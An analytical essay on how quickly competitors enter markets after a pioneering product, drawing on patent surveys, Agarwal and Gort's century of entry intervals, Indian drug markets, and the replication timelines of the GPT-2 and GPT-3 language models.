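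Companies patent anyway, and some of their reasons affect who can enter. Of the managers surveyed in 1994 who gave reasons for their latest product patent, 96 percent wanted to prevent copying and 82 percent wanted to stop rivals from patenting related inventions. Du Pont, for example, patented over 200 substitutes for nylon in the 1940s.

In electronics and similar industries, a single product can involve hundreds of patentable parts, so established firms exchange licences. A newcomer with no patents has little to offer in return. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this can keep new firms out, but their data don't show whether it does. If it does, a newcomer could know how to make a product but be unable to sell it without risking a patent suit.

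Something similar happened with electric lamps. Several inventors arrived at the carbon-filament lamp between 1879 and 1881, and many companies entered the business. Scherer describes how General Electric and its predecessors then bought other inventors' key patents, restricted the licences they exchanged and merged with competitors. By 1896 General Electric and Westinghouse, which shared patents, had 75 percent of the American market. Know-how had spread widely by then, but it wasn't enough to keep most smaller rivals in business for long.

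### Two surveys eleven years apart

The 1983 and 1994 surveys come closest in this research to measuring change. To make them comparable, Cohen and colleagues kept only firms with sales of at least $500 million, matched 33 industries and compared rankings instead of scores. Secrecy ranked among the two most effective ways to protect new products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. The number of industries with patents in the top two rose from 7 to 12, and the number with lead time in the top two fell from 28 to 18.

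Part of lead time's decline as a form of protection could come from the questionnaire, because the 1994 list included manufacturing capability and the earlier one didn't. The wording alone doesn't seem to explain the rise of secrecy, since Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time ranked it last among the main kinds of protection. A smaller American survey in 1995, with a scale like the one from 1983, still placed secrecy just behind lead time.

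Even so, it isn't clear whether more secrecy means that copying slowed down or sped up. Firms may have become better at keeping secrets, which would slow rivals down, or they may have started guarding information more closely because it was leaking faster. The comparison covers how firms protect themselves, but it has no second set of duplication times to compare with those from 1983.

Each of the four studies describes a single period, so none can establish a trend over the century. Levin and colleagues asked managers to name major innovations from the previous ten to fifteen years, and Cohen and colleagues asked about the previous three years. If duplication typically took one to three years in 1983, it might have taken equally long in 1900, or it might have taken twenty years.

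Mansfield cites one comparison over time that bears on how fast technology spreads. Of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries, the share less than five years old rose from about 27 percent in 1960–68 to about 75 percent in 1969–78. But these transfers were within companies, so the figures don't show that rivals got the technology any sooner.

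## 2001: Agarwal and Gort measure a century of shorter intervals

Agarwal and Gort measured the same interval, from a product's introduction to the entry of rivals, for 46 major products introduced over a hundred years. They could therefore show whether rivals came sooner as the century went on, which the surveys of copying couldn't.

The interval before rivals entered fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years in 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort conclude that most of the fall came from knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and that growing markets helped. These causes are harder to establish than the fall itself.

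### The products and their dates

Gort and Klepper's earlier collection also had 46 products, but the two lists can't be the same. Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, trace the 3.4-year average to the later study's last five products, which they date to 1980–84. Gort and Klepper had compiled their list by 1978, so at least those five must be new.

The later list includes patented drugs but no foods, drinks or household cleaning products, which Poletti and colleagues think companies may be able to develop faster. Its products also all looked significant in hindsight, so the averages describe only a small share of everything companies launch.

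Some pioneers may have shared the market with a few other firms before "later competitors" began to enter, as Agarwal and Gort (1996) had allowed. Lieberman and Montgomery defend the general practice of treating more than one firm as a first mover, since firms may enter at almost the same time and the exact dates are often uncertain.

The dates come from the Thomas Register, which appeared once a year, so each interval is a whole number of years and can be wrong by almost a year in either direction. That hardly matters for a wait of 33 years, but a recorded wait of three years could be anything from just over two to just under four.

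Annual records distort very short intervals the most. The spreadsheet program VisiCalc came out in May 1979, and its first rival, SuperCalc, followed nine months later. An annual record would put them one year apart. If they had come out in January and October of the same year, also nine months apart, the record would show no interval.

An average of only five products is also imprecise, even if every date is right. If rivals arrive at random, with the same chance every year, individual waits vary about as much as their average. With five products and a mean of 3.4 years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average then runs from about 1.7 to 10.5 years. The top of that range is still less than a third of 33 years. The small number of recent products could make the fall look larger or smaller than it was, but chance in the last cohort alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

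### From almost 33 years to 3.4

The interval fell from 33 years to 3.4, a factor of about 9.7, or 3.3 halvings. The annual rate of decline depends on the time between the two cohorts. The hundred years from 1887 to 1986 divide into five 20-year spans, the last being 1967–86. If the turn-of-the-century products belong to the first span, 1887–1906, the two midpoints are about 1897 and 1977, 80 years apart. The interval then halved about every 24 years, a decline of about 2.8 percent a year.

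The halving time doesn't depend much on the exact dates. If the last products all went on sale in 1980–84, as Poletti and colleagues say, the midpoints are about 85 years apart and the halving time is 26 years.

Comparing the two ends ignores everything in between. A regression uses all the products by fitting a trend through them, and Poletti and colleagues report the slope of Agarwal and Gort's as −0.0293 a year. The size of the fall indicates what that number must mean. If the slope were in years, the interval would have shortened by only 2.3 years over eight decades (0.0293 × 80), when the averages fell by almost 30. The slope makes sense if it applies to the logarithm of the interval:

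ln(interval) = constant − 0.0293 × year of introduction

In this form the interval shrinks by 2.9 percent a year and halves every 23.7 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.0293). An interval that starts at 33 years falls to 3.2 years after eight decades, which is so close to the cohort averages that the logarithmic reading is very probably right.

When an interval shrinks by a steady percentage, most of the reduction in years comes early. The first halving removes 16.5 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. At that rate, rivals would have taken 16 or 17 years to enter after a product introduced around 1921, about 8 years after one from 1945 and about 4 years after one from 1970. These figures come from a smooth curve, and the actual mid-century averages may have been noticeably higher or lower. But if the curve is roughly right, more than half of the shortening, in years, had happened by the early 1920s,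 too early for computers or modern telecommunications to explain it.

### Reasons to expect a longer or a shorter wait

Before turning to the data, Agarwal and Gort considered why the interval might have grown as well as why it might have shrunk. Several twentieth-century developments could have lengthened the interval by favouring whoever came first. Products became more complicated, which can make them expensive to copy. Network effects also became more important as the information economy grew, according to Lieberman and Montgomery.

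A leader can use the profits from one generation of a product to stay ahead in the next. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which spent heavily to build its skills in memory chips and then entered each new generation before its rivals. It could charge high prices while there was little competition, and it reinvested the money.

There were also good reasons to expect a shorter interval. Poletti and colleagues list several from Agarwal and Gort's study: information spread faster, firms took one another's products apart, more companies could enter, and markets became more global. Followers also avoid some of the pioneer's expenses, such as teaching buyers what the product is for and finding out by trial and error which design works. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that a follower who waits until most of the industry has settled on one design can skip the failed experiments.

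Many of a pioneer's advantages make it harder for rivals to succeed but not much harder for them to enter. Software Arts, which made VisiCalc, built close relationships with computer manufacturers, who sold the program with their machines. Poletti and colleagues consider SuperCalc and Microsoft's Multiplan superior products, yet neither could end VisiCalc's dominance of this sales channel. SuperCalc had still entered within nine months. Pioneers could therefore have become better at keeping their customers over the century even as rivals entered sooner and sooner.

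### The first firm's cost advantage

Agarwal and Gort's main explanation concerns one obstacle to entry, the absolute cost advantage. A firm has this advantage when it can make a product more cheaply than an entrant could at any scale of output, for example because only that firm has the know-how. An entrant can remove an advantage of scale by growing as large as the pioneer, but growing doesn't help if it wastes a third of its materials because it hasn't mastered the process.

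In a hypothetical example, a pioneer makes a machine for $60 and sells it for $80. A rival would need to earn $1 million a year from the machine to justify building a factory. The number of machines the rival must sell depends on its cost to make each one.

| Rival's cost per machine | Profit per machine | Yearly sales needed to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | −$10 | No number is enough |
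| $78 | $2 | 500,000 |
| $75 | $5 | 200,000 |
| $70 | $10 | 100,000 |
| $60 | $20 | 50,000 |

At a cost of $90 the rival loses money on every machine, and a bigger market would only increase its losses. It has to learn to make the machine more cheaply before a bigger market can help it.

Suppose the rival expects to sell 100,000 machines a year, so it will enter once it can make each one for $70. If the pioneer's know-how leaks slowly and the rival's cost falls from $90 by $1 a year, entry takes 20 years. If the know-how leaks quickly and the cost falls by $5 a year, entry takes four years. Now suppose the market is twice as large and the rival expects to sell 200,000. It can then enter once its cost reaches $75, which takes 15 years with the slow leak and three years with the fast one.

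In this example, the faster spread of know-how shortens the wait by 16 years and the larger market shortens it by five. Agarwal and Gort likewise conclude that the movement of know-how accounts for most of the change and that market growth adds to it. Other numbers would reverse the order. For instance, if anyone could make the machine for $60 from the start, a rival would be waiting only for sales to reach 50,000 a year, and know-how would not affect the delay.

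The length of the early waits gives some support to the idea that know-how delayed rivals. An American patent lasted 17 years at the time, so a single basic patent would have expired about halfway through a wait of 33 years. Skills that existed only in the pioneer's workshop could have kept rivals out for longer. However, some pioneers also prolonged their legal protection by acquiring more patents, as General Electric did with lamps.

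With a wait of 33 years, rivals to a product introduced in 1897 arrived, on average, in about 1930. The 33-year figure therefore reflects conditions during the First World War and the 1920s as well as those at the turn of the century. If know-how began to spread more easily in those later years, waits already under way would have ended sooner.

### How know-how reaches a rival

A pioneer's know-how leads another firm to enter the market only if it spreads beyond the pioneer, reaches a company that can use it, and lowers that company's expected costs enough to make entry worthwhile. Each of these steps could have become easier over the century.

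Competitors acquire a pioneer's know-how by the routes that the surveys of copying covered, such as hiring and publications. Agarwal and Gort refer to both knowledge and skills. A published article can reach every competitor at once, but skill mostly moves with people, so it spreads as fast as experienced staff change employers or train others. A chemist may learn from a journal which catalyst a pioneer uses and still need someone who has run the plant to get a decent yield.

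A company must be able to use the knowledge that leaks to it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this ability "absorptive capacity" in 1990. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that a firm builds it by investing in research and following a market closely, well before it has a product to sell. The same leak might have produced no rival in 1900 and several in 1980, if by then many more companies had laboratories and engineers in related fields.

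There is evidence that the last step, lower costs, can occur even where experience gives early firms a strong advantage. Lieberman studied 39 chemical processing industries in which costs fell considerably as producers gained experience. Newcomers entered despite the established firms' lead in experience, and he found that the spread of process technology had made this possible. His study compares industries, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that it grew stronger over the century.

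Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, studied 30 American product markets to learn why firms enter in the early years, when hardly anyone is buying. Growth in the number of patents related to the product was one of the strongest influences. More patenting went with more entry, whereas we would expect less entry if patents mainly kept competitors out. Bayus and colleagues take patenting as a sign that there is plenty left to invent, and they cite earlier research in which knowledge that spills over from innovators helps new firms to enter.

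This fits Agarwal and Gort's explanation, but plans to enter a market could also cause the patenting. A company may well patent its own version of a product before it enters, so patents would rise shortly before entry even if nobody had learned anything from a competitor. In their model, Bayus and colleagues allow prices and entry to affect each other, but they assume that entry doesn't affect patenting.

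### How growing markets help

A larger market allows a new firm to cover its fixed costs with a smaller share of total sales. If a factory has to sell 100,000 machines a year to pay for itself, a new rival needs half of all sales in a market of 200,000 machines, but only 5 percent in a market of two million.

Firms don't necessarily wait for those sales to appear, though. Buyers took only a few thousand personal computers a year between 1974 and 1981, and prices fell by about 20 percent a year, yet the number of manufacturers kept rising and reached 93. Sales took off in 1982, when they passed three million. Those manufacturers were presumably counting on the market to grow, since its size at the time can't have been their reason for entering.

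For a product like this, expected demand matters more than current demand. Lieberman and Montgomery note that established companies often do best to prepare and then enter just before sales start growing rapidly. If rapid growth comes after 5 years instead of 20, rivals that follow this advice will enter about 15 years sooner, even if they know no more about how to make the product.

Rapid growth did come sooner for later products. For each of their 30 products, Bayus and colleagues give the length of the introductory period, which is the years of low sales before the market takes off. The table groups 29 of them by the year they were first sold and leaves out the sewing machine, which dates from 1849. The last column is based on the average share of each market's manufacturers that were new in a given year of the introductory period.

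| First sold | Products | Mean introductory period (years) | Median share of manufacturers that were new each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1921 | 8 | 21 | 15% |
| 1935–1960 | 14 | 14 | 22% |
| 1970–1984 | 7 | 6 | 40% |

The share of new manufacturers is only weak evidence that entry sped up. Every manufacturer is new in a product's first year, so a short introductory period produces a high average by itself. The compact disc player has the highest share, 81 percent, and its introductory period lasted only two years.

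The average length of the introductory periods fell by a factor of about 3.4, while the entry interval fell by a factor of 9.7. If rivals had timed their entry only by the take-off in sales, the two should have fallen by similar proportions. If these figures are taken at face value, earlier demand could explain part of the shorter wait, but a good deal would remain for know-how to explain.

The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different sets of products. New firms entering a market also help sales take off, so faster entry may have caused some of the decline in the introductory period. If so, the figures overstate how much growing markets contributed.

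Introductory periods also varied widely among products from the same era. Electric blankets, first sold in 1915, had an introductory period of 37 years, while radios, first sold in 1919, had one of four years. Cars had 233 manufacturers at some point before their introductory period ended in 1908, so a product of the 1890s could attract many competitors in well under 33 years.

### Causes that the dates can't separate

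A trend over time can show that intervals became shorter, but not why. Over the same century, markets grew, communications improved, and more people trained as engineers. Anything that rose steadily between 1887 and 1986 will be correlated with a falling interval, whether or not it had any effect.

The number of potential entrants is especially hard to separate from the ease of copying. Suppose that three firms can make a product and each has a 1 percent chance of entering in any year. On average, the first will enter after about 34 years. If easier access to know-how raises each firm's chance to 11 percent, the average wait drops to 3.4 years. It also drops to 3.4 years if each firm's chance stays at 1 percent but the number of capable firms grows from 3 to 35.

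In the first case, copying has become much easier for each firm. In the second, it is as hard as ever for any one firm, but rivals enter sooner because more firms are trying. The recorded entry dates would look the same in both cases. In practice the two are connected, since spreading know-how more widely is one way to create more capable firms.

Comparing products from the same period is a better way to separate the causes. If market growth was the main influence, rivals should have entered soonest where markets grew fastest. If know-how mattered more, they should have entered soonest where the methods were easiest to learn, even if demand grew slowly. But the 46 products are spread over five 20-year spans, or about nine per span, and the last span apparently has five, so there are few products to compare within any one period. Agarwal and Gort write that the evidence "suggests" their explanation,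 and a stronger word would be hard to justify.

The kinds of products also changed. In Bayus and colleagues' list, all seven products first sold from 1970 onwards are electronic, such as video cassette recorders and cellular phones. Of the eight from 1890 to 1921, which include cars, outboard engines and vacuum cleaners, only the radio is electronic. Radio attracted as many as 42 manufacturers in its first four years. If electronic goods had always drawn competitors this quickly, the average wait would have fallen simply because more of the new products were electronic.

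Other electronic products developed much more slowly. Cathode ray tubes, first sold in 1935, had low sales for 14 years and never more than 14 manufacturers in that time. The introductory period for piezoelectric crystals, which keep radio transmitters on frequency, began in 1941 and lasted 32 years. A growing share of electronic products may have helped shorten the interval, but such products didn't always sell well early or attract competitors quickly.

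## After 2001: is the fall real, and is it faster copying?

The fall in the entry interval that Agarwal and Gort found could come from a changing mix of products, but also from wrong dates, too few products at either end of the century, or leaving out products that never attracted a rival. Even if the fall is real, it may not mean that firms became better at copying one another, because patents and weak demand also keep competitors away.

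### Dating the first sale

Agarwal took the year of commercial introduction for each of her 33 products from the Thomas Register, which gave her 1908 for phonograph records. But Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and companies were selling recordings long before 1908. Gort and Klepper counted from first sales and seem to have started much earlier. In Agarwal's data, the number of record makers peaked in 1925, when the product was 17 years old. In Gort and Klepper's, the shakeout began when it was 36. If the shakeout began at Agarwal's peak, their starting date was about 1889, 19 years before hers. This is a rough estimate, because the downturn in Agarwal's fitted curve for record makers isn't statistically significant and the industry may have had more than one peak.

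The interval before rivals entered depends on the start year. Agarwal's curve begins with about ten record makers in 1908. If the count starts that year, the first record company had no time alone in the market, but if it starts in 1889, the company could have been alone for up to 19 years.

Other old products have the same problem. The curve for combination locks (1912) begins with about seven makers, and the curve for outboard motors (1913) with about ten. Agarwal's date for paints is 1934, but people had been buying paint for centuries, so the heading presumably covers some newer kind. For such products, the Register's date is probably when the directory began listing them, which may be well after the first sale. The Register dates only from around 1900, so it can't record the first sale of anything older.

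If Agarwal and Gort dated their oldest products too late, the true interval at the turn of the century was longer than 33 years and the fall was larger than they reported. Dating errors would exaggerate the fall only if the early dates were too early or the recent ones too late. Even if every product in the earliest group was dated 19 years too early, the corrected average would be 14 years, still about four times 3.4 years.

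Smaller dating errors matter mainly when the wait is short. Agarwal dates electric blankets to 1916 and piezoelectric crystals to 1940, but her later work with Bayus and Kang dates them to 1915 and 1941. Even if every recent product had gone on sale a year before its recorded date, the average wait would rise only from 3.4 to 4.4 years.

### Few products at either end

Agarwal's 1998 list includes almost no products from the two periods that Agarwal and Gort later compared. The table groups the products on her list into five 20-year spans from 1887 to 1986.

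| Year of introduction | Products | Technical products |
|---|---|---|
| 1887–1906 | 0 | 0 |
| 1907–26 | 5 | 3 |
| 1927–46 | 15 | 8 |
| 1947–66 | 12 | 9 |
| 1967–86 | 1 | 1 |

The only product after 1966 is the video cassette recorder. The 2001 study uses a different sample of 46 products, five of them recent by Poletti and colleagues' count. The number of products in the 33-year average is less clear. Agarwal and Gort give only the total of 46 in their abstract, and Lieberman and Montgomery repeat the average without saying how many products it covers. The group is unlikely to be large, since Agarwal's earlier list has no products that old.

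How much this matters depends on how widely the waits varied. If rivals arrive at random, with the same chance every year, an average of 33 years is compatible with these true averages:

| Products behind the average | 95 percent confidence interval for the true average (years) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 to 270 |
| 3 | 14 to 160 |
| 5 | 16 to 100 |
| 9 | 19 to 72 |

On the same assumption, the true average for the five recent products is at most about 10.5 years. Chance would therefore be unlikely to explain the whole difference even with only two early products, but with one, the two ranges would overlap.

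The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. The comparison uses only three early products and five recent ones, so the true interval could have shrunk by a factor of about 2.4 to about 50. The reported factor of 9.7 is a reasonable central estimate, but it is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

Agarwal and Gort's trend line uses all 46 products, which is a strength. But 27 of the 33 products in Agarwal's earlier list date from 1927–66, and the 2001 sample may well be concentrated in the same years. If the interval halved every 24 years, it fell from about 10 years in the middle of 1927–46 to about 6 years in the middle of 1947–66. Dating errors of a few years could hide or create a difference of that size.

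### Products that never attracted a rival

A product that has had only one maker has no date for the arrival of competitors, so a researcher may leave it out. The omission would affect recent products most. A product first sold in 1897 had nine decades to attract a rival by 1986. Agarwal's own counts of firms stop in 1991, and if the counts in the 2001 study stop at about the same time, a product first sold in 1982 had only nine years. Any longer wait would be missing from the data, so the average wait would be too short.

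The size of this error is easy to calculate if rivals arrive at random. Let m be the true average wait and T the number of years covered by the data. Among products that attract a rival within T years, the average wait is

m − T / (e^(T/m) − 1)

The table uses T = 9. Its last column shows how many products a researcher would have to start with, on average, to end up with five that had rivals.

| True average wait (years) | Average among products with rivals (years) | Share with rivals within nine years | Products needed to find five with rivals |
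|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4 | 78% | 6 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 59% | 8 |
| 33 | 4.3 | 24% | 21 |

The top row is more plausible than the bottom one. In the top row, a true average of six years would produce a recorded average of 3.4 if only one or two products were missing. In the bottom row, rivals took as long to arrive in the 1980s as they had at the turn of the century, and the recorded average could still be as low as 4.3 years. But that would require about 16 other major products from the early 1980s to have had a single maker until 1991, and it is hard to think of even a few.

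Leaving out products that still have no rival could therefore make the recent interval look several years too short, but this is unlikely to account for the whole fall. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping these products in the data, recording their wait as "at least nine years", and using statistical methods for survival times, which can handle such incomplete records.

Changes in product definitions are harder to correct for, and they were one reason Agarwal had to drop 15 of Gort and Klepper's 46 products. Losing products this way doesn't necessarily bias the interval, since a change of heading in the 1970s has no obvious connection with how soon rivals arrived in the 1930s.

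However, a broader product definition can shorten the interval directly. Agarwal replaced penicillin and streptomycin with a single product, antibiotics, dated to 1948. A company that makes only streptomycin counts as a competitor in the antibiotics market but not in the penicillin market. Agarwal's curve for antibiotics begins with about five makers, some of which may have had no direct competitor for their own drug. If recent products tend to be defined more broadly than old ones, the average interval will fall even if competition stays the same.

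### What kept rivals out of phonograph records?

Phonograph records are a good test of the claim that a long wait means slow copying. Both earlier collections include them, so Agarwal and Gort probably did too. If the first record company did have the market to itself for most of the years from 1889 to 1908, rivals might have lacked the know-how to make records cheaply enough, as Agarwal and Gort's explanation implies. But patents or weak demand could also have kept them out.

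Emile Berliner patented the gramophone, which plays flat discs, in 1887. A patent issued that year expired in 1904, and by 1908 there were about ten record makers. In 1895, someone who knew how to press a record might still have had to obtain a licence, find a different method or risk a lawsuit. The dates fit well with the idea that patents delayed rivals, but later patents on improvements may have mattered as much as the original.

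Demand may have been weak because a record is useless without a machine to play it. Until enough households had bought a player, rivals had little reason to build a second record factory. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a similar difficulty in semiconductor manufacturing, where firms that moved first into a new generation of equipment did badly if other suppliers hadn't yet solved problems with the materials it needed.

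Agarwal's sales figures for records begin in 1909. Sales grew by about 8.5 percent a year at first, compared with an average of 28 percent for the 17 products with data. Prices fell by less than 2 percent a year, compared with almost 10 percent. Demand for records may always have grown slowly, or the market, which was already 20 years old in 1909, may have passed its period of fast growth.

More detailed data could separate the three explanations. If most rivals entered just after an important patent expired, patents were probably the obstacle. If they entered as sales of players took off, they had probably been waiting for customers. A steady flow of new companies founded by the pioneer's former employees would suggest that a lack of know-how had held rivals back. Annual totals that begin in 1908, when about ten companies were already in the business, can't show any of these patterns. If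 the early date is right, phonograph records are therefore evidence of a long interval before rivals entered, but not of slow copying.

Patents don't easily explain the fall over the whole century, because an American patent lasted 17 years throughout the period. Patents could be responsible only if fewer major products had a strong basic patent, or if courts became less willing to enforce such patents. Either is possible but hard to check, because nobody in 1900 was asking firms how long patents delayed their imitators, as Mansfield and his co-authors later did.

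Weak demand has similar limits as an explanation, since personal computers attracted dozens of manufacturers while sales were still tiny.

### Short waits without copying

A short entry interval does not necessarily mean fast copying. The Mark-8 and the MCM-70 both went on sale in 1974, which left almost no time for the maker of one to copy the other. When several firms are already working on the same idea, the interval measures the gap between their finishing dates rather than how long copying takes.

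A customer can also bring a rival into the market. Agarwal's 12 products from 1947–66 include guided missiles, rocket engines, jet engines, radar antenna assemblies and nuclear reactors. Governments were major early buyers of all five, and a government that doesn't want to depend on one supplier can pay a second company to enter. Know-how may well spread faster in such a market, but that would be due to the buyer's policy rather than a general improvement in firms' ability to copy.

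Lieberman and Montgomery point out that competitors respond to a pioneer by substitution as well as imitation. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer, and the personal computer later took much of its market. A study of entry into minicomputers would miss this threat because the personal computer was a different product. The entry interval leaves out some of the competition that doesn't involve copying, but it also includes some of it.

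### How quickly households adopt new products

Studies of other kinds of speed can show whether a trend like this tends to survive closer examination. Christophe Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* measured how quickly US households bought 31 electrical goods between 1923 and 1996, so its results are about buyers, not manufacturers.

His method assumes that ownership follows an S-shaped curve towards some maximum level. A single number, the slope, determines how quickly it rises. The time ownership takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum is

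time = ln(81) / slope ≈ 4.39 / slope

The average slope was about 0.48, which corresponds to 9.2 years for a product to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum, and it increased by about 0.09 per decade. The estimated time was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5 percent in 1980.

The time households took to adopt new products therefore halved over 34 years, a fall of about 2 percent a year. Agarwal and Gort's interval shrank faster, by 2.9 percent a year, though the periods and products differ.

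The acceleration disappears when Van den Bulte accounts for purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the changing mix of products. Personal computers and video cassette recorders, which had competing technical standards from early on, spread faster than other products after 5 percent of households owned them. So did radios, televisions and cellular phones, which needed large investments in infrastructure. Products with competing standards appear only late in the data, so they make recent adoption look faster.

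The acceleration was still real. Households adopted the later products about twice as fast, but apparently for reasons such as higher incomes, not because people had become more willing to try new things. Similarly, the entry interval may have fallen because markets were richer and products were different, even if each firm was no better at copying.

Van den Bulte could separate causes better than Agarwal and Gort could, because he could follow each product's adoption through booms and recessions and compare its speed at different times. Agarwal and Gort had only one entry interval for each product. But even Van den Bulte's data can't fully separate rising incomes from other steady trends.

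### How long computer models stay on sale

Bayus (1998) tested the popular belief that product lives are getting shorter. He measured the time from introduction to withdrawal for desktop personal computer models introduced between 1974 and 1992. Lifetimes did not shorten over time, either for the models or for the technologies behind them. Manufacturers had not systematically shortened the lives of their products either.

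He did find that firms that had entered the industry more recently kept their models on the market for less time than established firms did. These newer firms tended to use existing technology. As they become more numerous, the average product lifetime can fall even if no firm changes its behaviour.

Suppose that established firms sell each model for four years and newcomers sell each model for two. If newcomers make 20 percent of the models, the average model is sold for 3.6 years. If their share rises to 60 percent, the average drops to 2.8 years. A changing mix of products could shorten the average entry interval in the same way.

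The speed of entry should also be treated separately from the speed of model turnover. In personal computers, rivals entered the market almost at once, but models didn't turn over any faster during almost two decades of fierce competition.

### Indian drugs before and after stronger patents

A change in Indian law is a better test of what patents do. Bhaskarabhatla and Chatterjee (2015), in *First-Mover Advantages Before and After TRIPS*, studied 120 new drug markets in India over 13 years. TRIPS is an international agreement on patents and other intellectual property. Until 2005, India gave drug companies patents only on manufacturing processes, for five to seven years, so another company could legally sell the same drug if it used a different process. In January 2005, India began granting 20-year patents on the drugs themselves.

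On average, the first company in these markets was alone for only a few months. The average market had 1.78 producers in its first month, five within a year, ten within four years and 15 within nine. Many of these drugs were already on sale abroad, and Indian companies were experienced at working out how to make them. So where copying is easy and legal, the interval can be much shorter than 3.4 years.

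Early entrants still had an advantage. The first company's average market share fell from 100 to 62 percent in the first year and settled at around 40 percent in the long run. In markets that already existed in 1999, the number of producers doubled in six years, yet the original firms together kept 88 percent of sales.

Bhaskarabhatla and Chatterjee then compared markets created in 1999–2004 with those created in 2005–2011, when patents were stronger. The first company's market share fell faster in the later group. By some of their estimates, the change in the law reduced the first company's advantage by as much as 50 percent. They argue that the threat of patent lawsuits made early entrants more cautious, so they started on a smaller scale and, as a result, gained less from experience and had less of a lead in marketing and distribution.

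The new law probably wasn't the only change. Foreign companies were also buying Indian drug makers, for example. First movers lost ground in the older markets too, though by less. That fits the patent explanation, since many patents in those markets had probably expired and the new law would have mattered less there. But a general change in the industry could also have contributed.

The comparison covers the first company's market share after rivals arrive, so it doesn't show whether stronger patents made rivals arrive later. For some drugs, the law clearly did decide who could sell and when. In March 2012, India allowed a local company, Natco, to make Bayer's patented cancer drug Nexavar in return for a royalty of 6 percent of sales. By some estimates, Bayer's price had put the drug out of reach of 98 percent of the Indian patients who needed it. There was demand for the drug and Natco was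 able to make it, but it needed permission. In a case like this, a long interval before rivals enter would be evidence about patent law, not about how hard the drug was to copy.

These results don't transfer directly to Agarwal and Gort's products. Lieberman and Montgomery distinguish products that are new to the world from those that are new only to a country, and the first firm to sell the second kind may not have invented anything. The Indian figures still show how much the entry interval can depend on what the law permits.

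### Has anyone extended the series past 1986?

No study appears to have extended Agarwal and Gort's series beyond 1986, so there is no comparable figure for the era of the internet, mobile phones and most modern software.

Lieberman and Montgomery think the trend has probably continued. They cite a 2003 paper by Vakratsas, Rao and Kalyanaram, which found that followers entered more quickly in newer product categories, though this did not completely remove the pioneer's advantage. The finding supports the direction of the trend but can't extend the series, because it concerns the timing of followers in general and the series measures the wait for the first one.

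For example, suppose five companies follow a pioneer after 6, 14, 30, 50 and 75 months. If the entry interval ends with the first follower, it is at most 6 months, but the followers take 35 months on average. That average could fall because the slow companies became faster, even if the pioneer was alone for just as long.

*New Product Introduction* (Dacko, Stoneman and Kastrinaki, 2015) covers 99 companies that followed others into the American market for low-fat foods in the 1990s. Some launched a competing product within months, while others took more than six years.

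Dacko and colleagues divided each company's response into four stages: noticing the new market, becoming interested in it, developing a product and launching it. Companies differed in how quickly they moved through every stage, and those better at absorbing news of outside developments tended to react faster. Development is the stage most like copying, but a company can also be late because it was slow to notice the market or become interested in it. For instance, a company with a successful full-fat product may hesitate to launch a low-fat version that would take sales from it.

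The low-fat study covers only one class of product in one decade. To continue Agarwal and Gort's series, someone would need to date the first sale and the start of competition for several dozen major products introduced since 1986, including those that still have only one maker.

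## 2019 to 2024: the first measurements of copying between AI developers

AI developers leave better records of who caught up with whom than the makers of most earlier products did. They announce their models on a known date and publish test scores, so we can tell both when a rival entered and when its model became as good as the leader's. The Thomas Register shows only when rivals entered.

The products are large language models, programs trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This training also enables them to answer questions and write essays and computer code.

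### What it takes to reproduce a model

To reproduce a large language model, a rival needs a method, data, computing power and skilled staff. The method is the design of the model and the settings for training it. The data are billions of words of text, mostly from the web. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, this takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. The staff have to keep the chips working together and notice when training goes wrong. A rival that obtains a copy of the finished parameters already has the model, so it can skip all of this.

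Computing power is by far the most expensive of the four. Ben Cottier, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), estimates that a typical project of the GPT-3 generation spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and about 31 times as much as raw training text would have cost. Both estimates are rough, and the first could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Developers' spending on computing was still very unequal in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times more than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

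### GPT-2: a copy in six months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper on the method but released only a much smaller version, because it was worried about misuse. Anyone who wanted the full version had to train it themselves.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried first. In June 2019 he announced a model of the same size, trained on computers that Google let him use for free. When he tested it properly, he found it was closer in quality to OpenAI's smallest version.

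Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, did better. They published their copy on 22 August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, and reported that it predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard tests they tried. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000. On 13 August, the chip company NVIDIA had announced a model of similar design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, 75 days after the Brown copy.

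Leahy and the Brown graduates started from the same published method, and neither had to pay for computing. One copy was poor and the other good, which suggests that skill in training mattered even at this small scale, though two attempts are too few to prove it.

### GPT-3: seven months or twenty-three

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, so copying it would cost far more than the $50,000 that had been enough for the earlier model.

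Cottier made the first detailed study of how such a model spreads. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted around 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it used the same basic approach and its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train GPT-3. His standard for a true replication was stricter. The developer had to train the same design from scratch and come within 2 percent of the original's performance on the same tests.

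| Event | Date | Time since GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind produces a better model, Gopher | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Other developers begin to produce comparable models | May 2021 | 12 months |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 18 months |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B, an explicit copy | May 2022 | 23 months |

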